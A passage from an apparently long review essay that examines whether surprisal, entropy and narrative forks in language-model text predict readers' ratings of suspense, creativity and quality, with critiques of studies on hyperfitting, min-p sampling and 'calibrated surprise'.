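The result is zero for "tea" and "toast", the control pair with the same entropy and surprisals, because neither word changes her chances. So if readers share the model's expectations, a fork under this definition is a moment of suspense, but not every high-entropy position is.

The formula doesn't account for what is at stake. Suppose Billy's chance of dying is 5% before the doctor speaks, and changes to 0% if the doctor says "benign" or 100% if the doctor says "malignant". The result is 0.0475, less than half of Nora's, although most readers would probably be more anxious about the tumour. Ely and colleagues allow for this by giving some states more weight. Wilmot and Keller based the weights on how emotional each sentence was, as scored by a sentiment classifier.

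They couldn't calculate readers' beliefs about every possible ending, so they used a sentence embedding as the state. Their model, built on the first version of GPT, scored up to 100 possible next sentences at each point. They tested its predictions on 200 stories, each 25 to 75 sentences long, from a Reddit writing forum. Five people read each story one sentence at a time and recorded whether the dramatic tension had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They recorded no change at half of the sentences and a rise at 38%.

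Uncertainty reduction based on embeddings predicted these judgements of suspense best, and was nearly as accurate as a human reader. This suggests that suspense depends more on how much the story could change than on how improbable the latest sentence was. But the test used whole sentences, and distances between embeddings can reflect setting as well as plot. Wilmot and Keller also used the measure to predict turning points in film synopses. Turning points are larger units than event boundaries, where readers sense that one event has ended and another has begun, and predicting either wouldn't show that readers enjoy them.

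They rejected the kind of five-sentence stories that Bigelow and colleagues used, because crowdworkers had written them to meet a narrow brief, not to interest a reader. A fork in such a story may change the ending without creating much suspense.

Suspense may not require uncertainty. The prologue of *Romeo and Juliet* reveals that the lovers will die, and Wilmot and Keller cite research in which people felt suspense on a second reading. Someone who already knows Nora's fate can still dread the moment when her brother finds the letter. Even a perfect estimate of a reader's uncertainty about the ending would not capture that dread.

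### Creativity ratings depend on the reader

A story with a well-worn plot can be suspenseful without being creative. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied creativity ratings directly. They asked 60 people and 60 instruction-tuned models for stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot. After exclusions, they had 431 stories.

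Their measure of surprise is quite different from token surprisal. For a story of n sentences, it is:

surprise = 2/(n − 1) × Σ |D(i) − D(i−1)|

D(i) is the average distance in meaning between the main words of sentence i. The score adds up how much D(i) changes from each sentence to the next, so values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 give a score of 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5. The formula therefore compares how spread out the words are within each sentence, although Ismayilzada and colleagues describe it as measuring the distance between consecutive sentences. It also doesn't use the probability of any word. A story with a surprising event in every sentence would score zero if D(i) were the same for each sentence.

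Two experts, 96 members of the public and three language models rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale. The table shows how much higher each group rated human stories than AI stories. It also shows the coefficients for three of the six automatic measures used in a regression to predict the ratings.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories minus AI stories (points) | +1.25 | −1.19 | −1.85 |
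| Surprise | 0.09 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| Distance from other stories with the same three words | 0.56 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
| Number of different words | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Surprise predicted slightly higher ratings from experts and slightly lower ones from language models. Ismayilzada and colleagues write that non-experts' ratings also fell with surprise, but that result could easily be due to chance. For the experts, a story's distance from other stories with the same three words had about six times the effect of surprise.

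The coefficients may partly reflect who wrote the stories. Human stories scored higher on both surprise and distance from other stories, and the regression didn't control for whether the author was human. Since the experts preferred human stories and the other two groups preferred AI stories, both measures would tend to have positive coefficients for the experts and negative ones for the other groups, as they do in the table. A regression on the human stories alone would show whether surprise matters in itself.

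Each expert rated all 431 stories, while the non-experts read an average of about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the AI stories. An expert who read them all might have grown tired of the phrase, which a non-expert might not have noticed in 14 stories. The difference between experts and non-experts could therefore come partly from exposure rather than training or taste. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so their own preferences could also have affected the results.

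The groups even disagreed about which stories were surprising. Experts rated human stories 3.20 for surprise and AI stories 1.68, while non-experts rated them 2.21 and 2.96. No single surprisal score, from any model, could match both sets of ratings. Within each group, ratings of surprise, originality, effectiveness and creativity were highly correlated, so people may have been giving much the same overall judgment on all four scales.

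### Rare phrases under close reading

A rating of a whole story can't show which choices earned it. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying those choices by asking professional writers about individual phrases. The researchers took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker* and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 more from summaries of the same passages. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each.

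The 26 writers read closely and marked whether each highlighted phrase made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was novel. Saakyan and colleagues counted a phrase as creative only if it passed all three tests. They collected 8,618 judgements of 2,783 phrases.

They compared these judgements with n-gram novelty, which measures how rare a sequence of words is in a large collection of text, here the trillions of tokens used to train the models. To estimate a word's probability, a program finds the longest sequence before it that occurs in the collection and counts how often the word follows that sequence. The novelty score is the perplexity calculated from these probabilities, so it is a form of average surprisal based on phrase counts rather than a neural network's predictions.

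Readers were more likely to judge rarer phrases creative. An increase of one standard deviation in the log of the novelty score multiplied the odds by 1.96. Yet readers judged phrases in the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time. These results are compatible because creative phrases are uncommon. If readers judged 5% of ordinary phrases creative, multiplying the odds by 1.96 would raise the share to only about 9%.

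Common phrases could also be creative. A quarter of the phrases that at least one writer found creative had below-average novelty scores. One was "knowing that he wouldn't", which a writer praised for its blunt insight into a character. GPT-5's phrase "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was very rare but did not make sense in context.

Rare phrases in the models' writing were less likely than common ones to make sense in context, which was not true of human writing. Each standard deviation of novelty lowered the odds that a phrase made sense by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2, the larger and newer model. So a rare phrase by a model seems more likely to be a mistake than an equally rare one by a professional writer. Searching a model's stories for surprising words would turn up many errors.

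Saakyan and colleagues selected about half of the phrases in each passage for rating, partly by how rare they were, and let the writers highlight other creative ones. They didn't check whether a different phrase would have changed the rest of the passage. Most of the phrases probably weren't forks, and a description can be creative without affecting the plot.

### Too little surprise or too much

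Readers might prefer a moderate amount of surprise. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne explored the idea that people like things of medium complexity best, so that a graph of pleasure against complexity looks like an upside-down U. Sahu and Vechtomova mention studies of music and product design that found this pattern, but also strong evidence that individual preferences vary. For stories, the simplest version of the hypothesis is:

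pleasure = a × surprise − b × surprise²

Pleasure rises until surprise reaches a / 2b, then falls. This could explain some of the conflicting results, since more surprise would seem to help if most of a study's stories were too predictable for its readers, and to hurt if most were too strange. Readers may also have different peaks. For example, someone who has read hundreds of ghost stories may prefer stranger ones than a new reader would.

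The hypothesis is hard to refute if researchers can decide after seeing the results which side of the peak their readers were on. A fair test would estimate each reader's peak from one set of stories and use it to predict that reader's ratings of another set. The stories would have to range from too predictable to too strange.

Sahu and Vechtomova used the idea to motivate an experiment on song lyrics written by an AI system. They labelled 3,025 lines as inspiring or not, and eight other people rated 200 of them. "Inspiring" meant that a line had emotional impact and gave the reader ideas, so a line could count as inspiring even if nobody would keep it in a finished song. Tastes differed, with two people agreeing on about 65% of the lines on average.

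Sahu and Vechtomova report which features predicted the labels for five of the ten people. They calculated surprisal and entropy with GPT-2 rather than the system that wrote the lines, so entropy here measures GPT-2's uncertainty about the text. Surprisal was not significant for any of the five. Entropy was significant for one of them, an author of the paper, who found higher-entropy lines less inspiring (p = 0.034). With five independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 23%.

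This is weak evidence against an inverted U, because the regression had no squared term. If the lines were spread evenly around a reader's peak, a linear fit would be flat even though surprise mattered. The regression also included two nearly identical measures of how often neighbouring words occur together. For one person, these had coefficients of 59 and −55, a sign that the regression couldn't separate the effects of closely related features. The estimates for surprisal and entropy could have the same problem.

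### Is a good choice a "calibrated surprise"?

The amount of surprise may matter less than whether it fits the story. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, argue that good writing consists of choices that are rare but almost forced by their context. They express this as mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

X is the writer's choice, and Y is all the constraints on it, including character, plot, diction and theme. H(X) is high if the choice is hard to predict without knowing the constraints, and H(X | Y) is near zero if the constraints leave almost no alternative. An unpredictable choice is noise if nothing in the story supports it, and even a well-supported choice is formulaic if it is predictable.

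One of their examples is a scene from the film *L.A. Confidential*. A detective insults a woman because he takes her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star, but she is the real star. His mistake surprises the audience but makes sense afterwards, because the film has already established a prostitution ring that uses lookalikes, a detective who knows nothing about Hollywood, and a partner who enjoys watching him make a fool of himself.

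Zou and Xu go further and claim that meeting every constraint automatically makes a choice surprising. If each of four constraints rules out 80% of the options, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, remain. But those few options can still hold a large share of the probability. Suppose there are 1,000 possible next words, and the only one that satisfies every constraint is "opened", which had a 50% chance before the constraints were considered. Only 0.1% of the options remain, but the surprisal of "opened" is just 1 bit.

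To test the theory, Zou and Xu used 20 passages by 13 authors. A team member with over 20 years of professional writing experience rewrote each passage to be more formulaic and less closely tied to its context. They then used Qwen1.5-7B, a small base model, to measure the surprisal of both versions with and without the preceding text. They estimated I(X; Y) as the average surprisal without that text minus the average with it. The original had the higher estimate in all 20 pairs, with a mean of 0.69 bits per token compared with 0.32 for the rewrites.

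No readers rated the original or rewritten passages. The person who rewrote them knew which property counts as valuable under the theory and tried to weaken that property, so a lower score partly shows that the rewriting succeeded. The pairs also weren't independent, since seven came from one author.

The original was less surprising than the rewritten version in 10 of the 20 pairs when surprisal was measured without the preceding text, so rarity alone didn't distinguish them. When the preceding text was included, as it would be for a reader, the original was less surprising in 14 pairs. The experiment therefore supports the idea that good passages fit their context, but not that they are more surprising.

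The estimate is essentially the PMI that Sui calculated for professional fiction, but the two sets of results suggest different conclusions. In Sui's study, authors had lower PMI than models, and the reward model's quality scores fell slightly as PMI rose. A high PMI need not mean good writing. In the earlier example of Nora's letter, "opened" had a much higher PMI than "ate", although "opened" was the more obvious choice. A cliché that suits the situation can therefore be mistaken for a calibrated surprise under this measure.

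The theory is even harder to test than the estimate. Zou and Xu define calibration as agreement between the author's intention, the reader's reasonable expectations and the logic of reality, all reaching a positive conclusion about the work. The definition therefore already includes the favourable judgement that calibration is supposed to explain. They also define the probabilities relative to an "ideal reader" who understands everything in the text, so if real readers disliked a calibrated passage, Zou and Xu could reply that those readers had missed something.

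A test of this theory would measure expectation, fit and quality separately. One group could read up to the choice and predict what happens next. A second group could read past it and rate how well it fits, and a third could rate the quality of the story. The theory predicts that unexpected choices that fit well will receive the best quality ratings. Surprise would add nothing if fit alone predicted those ratings just as well.

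Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, propose a related score that doesn't need an ideal reader. For a request z and a text x, it is:

score = log p(z | x) − log p(x | z)

The first term is high if someone could guess the request from the text, and the second raises the score if the text is an unlikely response. If the request is for a story about a sealed letter, a story in which Nora eats the letter would score high on both terms, because it is unlikely but a reader could still guess the request. A list of random words would score high only on the second. In practice, Franceschelli and Musolesi divide each term by its length and measure each word's probability relative to the model's top choice.

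When Franceschelli and Musolesi trained a small Llama model to raise this score, the number of distinct answers it gave in ten attempts at a prompt rose from 4.3 to 8.7, with no significant change in an automatic quality rating. But when they trained another Llama model to write poems, its adherence to the requested line structure fell from 0.36 to 0.08 unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. A model can also get a high score by repeating the request or by writing something unpredictable but meaningless. They leave testing whether the score agrees with human judgement to future work.

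### Readers' reactions to low-entropy models

Studies that compare existing texts can't rule out other differences between them. Another approach is to change how a model spreads its probability and see whether readers prefer the new output. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this by training models repeatedly on 2,000 short extracts of fiction until the models could predict them almost perfectly. This normally makes a model worse on any other text. The "hyperfitted" models gave most of their probability to one word at almost every position and predicted new text badly, but their own writing improved.

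For each of 300 real texts, a third of them fiction, three people saw the opening and two continuations, the original and one by a model. The table shows how often they preferred the model's version or judged it equally good.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Entropy | 96-token continuation | 224-token continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, greedy decoding | 3.47 | 35.0% | 25.6% |
| Original, random sampling | 3.47 | 50.5% | 38.5% |
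| Hyperfitted, greedy decoding | 1.46 | 50.1% | 42.9% |

The entropy figures, probably in bits, describe the models' predictions on the original texts. Hyperfitting more than halved the entropy, and readers liked the greedy output much better. Much of the improvement probably came from less repetition, since ordinary models often get stuck in loops under greedy decoding. The hyperfitted model did no better than random sampling on short continuations, and its lead of 4.4 percentage points on long ones could be due to chance.

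On the fiction texts alone, the share for long greedy continuations rose from 21.9% to 41.0% when Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted the model on fiction, and to 59.3% when they hyperfitted it on news. They found no clear link between the subject of the training data and the kind of text that improved.

So a model doesn't need high entropy to write text that people like. The experiment also shows that a text's surprisal may have little to do with how surprising readers find it. The same human-written texts averaged about 3.7 bits of surprisal per token under the original model and 6.7 under the hyperfitted one, though they were no more surprising to read.

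Low entropy didn't mean that only one continuation was possible. When Carlsson and colleagues trained the same model on the same extracts in a different order, about 30% of its top choices changed. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so these differences came from the order of the training data. A researcher who looks for forks by sampling from one hyperfitted model might therefore miss alternatives that another hyperfitted model would have written.

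### Do readers prefer a different sampler?

Sampling methods change a model's choices without retraining it. Min-p sampling discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. If that fraction is 0.1, a word needs a probability of at least 0.09 to be kept when the top word has 0.9, but only 0.02 when the top word has 0.2. The method therefore tends to keep more candidates where the model is uncertain.

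A 2024 paper by Nguyen and colleagues claimed that people consistently rated the output of min-p more highly than that of top-p, a common method that keeps the most likely words up to a fixed total probability. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original analysis had left out a third of the scores, those for basic sampling, which adjusts only the temperature. Nguyen and colleagues had also combined all the settings in a single test, including one in which top-p was so restrictive that it performed badly.

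Schaeffer and colleagues used ratings from 53 people to compare min-p with each of the other methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Five of the 12 comparisons significantly favoured min-p before correction for the number of tests. After correction, only the comparison with basic sampling on quality at a temperature of 3 still significantly favoured it. In written comments, more people said they preferred basic sampling than min-p.

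Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study, in which people read one complete story per setting instead of three short paragraphs. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p had an advantage only in settings where every method scored below its best. A writer could get better results from any of the methods by lowering the temperature.

These criticisms undermine the claim that min-p is consistently better, but they don't prove that it has no benefit. All 12 differences in the first study favoured min-p, although they weren't independent because the same people and texts appeared in several comparisons. A small but real advantage could still fail to reach significance after a strict correction. At most, the ratings suggest that min-p limits the damage at high temperatures.

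A newer method tries to choose words that keep the story open. Count Bayesie's *Making LLMs Better at Creative Writing using Entropy*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a sampler that looks one token ahead. It multiplies the probability of each candidate word by the entropy of the token that would come after it:

score(w) = p(w) × H(next token after w)

The sampler calculates entropy over only the most likely next tokens and scales it to between 0 and 1. Suppose the entropy is 0.2 after "opened", because "it" nearly always follows, and 0.6 after "hid". Multiplying each word's probability by the entropy after it gives 0.75 × 0.2 for "opened" and 0.25 × 0.6 for "hid". Both scores are 0.15, so the two words become equally likely. In one version, the balance between probability and future entropy varies in a wave, so predictable and unpredictable passages alternate.

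The only evidence that this sampling method improves stories is that the author found the results refreshing. Count Bayesie treats a forced next word as a sign of cliché, but a word can have many possible successors that all lead to the same plot. After "Billy woke up on", the sampler would reward "the" because either "sofa" or "couch" could follow. Resampling could show whether the method favours words that lead to different plots, and a blind comparison could show whether other people like the stories.

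### Ratings at forks

None of these studies collected readers' ratings at forks found by resampling. Merrill and Srivastava tested readers near points where the likely outcome shifted, but asked them to predict deception rather than rate the writing.

A study of forks in fiction could use the pairs already described for patching. Four groups of readers would each read one continuation, from "opened" or "hid" at the fork, or from "tea" or "toast" in the control pair. Before reaching that word, readers could say what they expected to happen and how tense they felt. After the story, they could rate its creativity and their enjoyment of it. If these ratings differed more between the branches of the fork than between those of the control pair, the fork would matter to readers as well as to the plot.

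Each reader would see only one continuation, and a dull one could make "hid" look like a bad choice even if most of its continuations are good. The comparison therefore needs many continuations of each branch. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, non-experts' creativity ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.78 points across stories by the same kind of author. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 106 stories per branch for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference at a single fork. Averaging over many forks would require fewer stories at each one, but if "hid" improved Nora's story and an equally surprising word spoiled another, the two effects could cancel out in the average.
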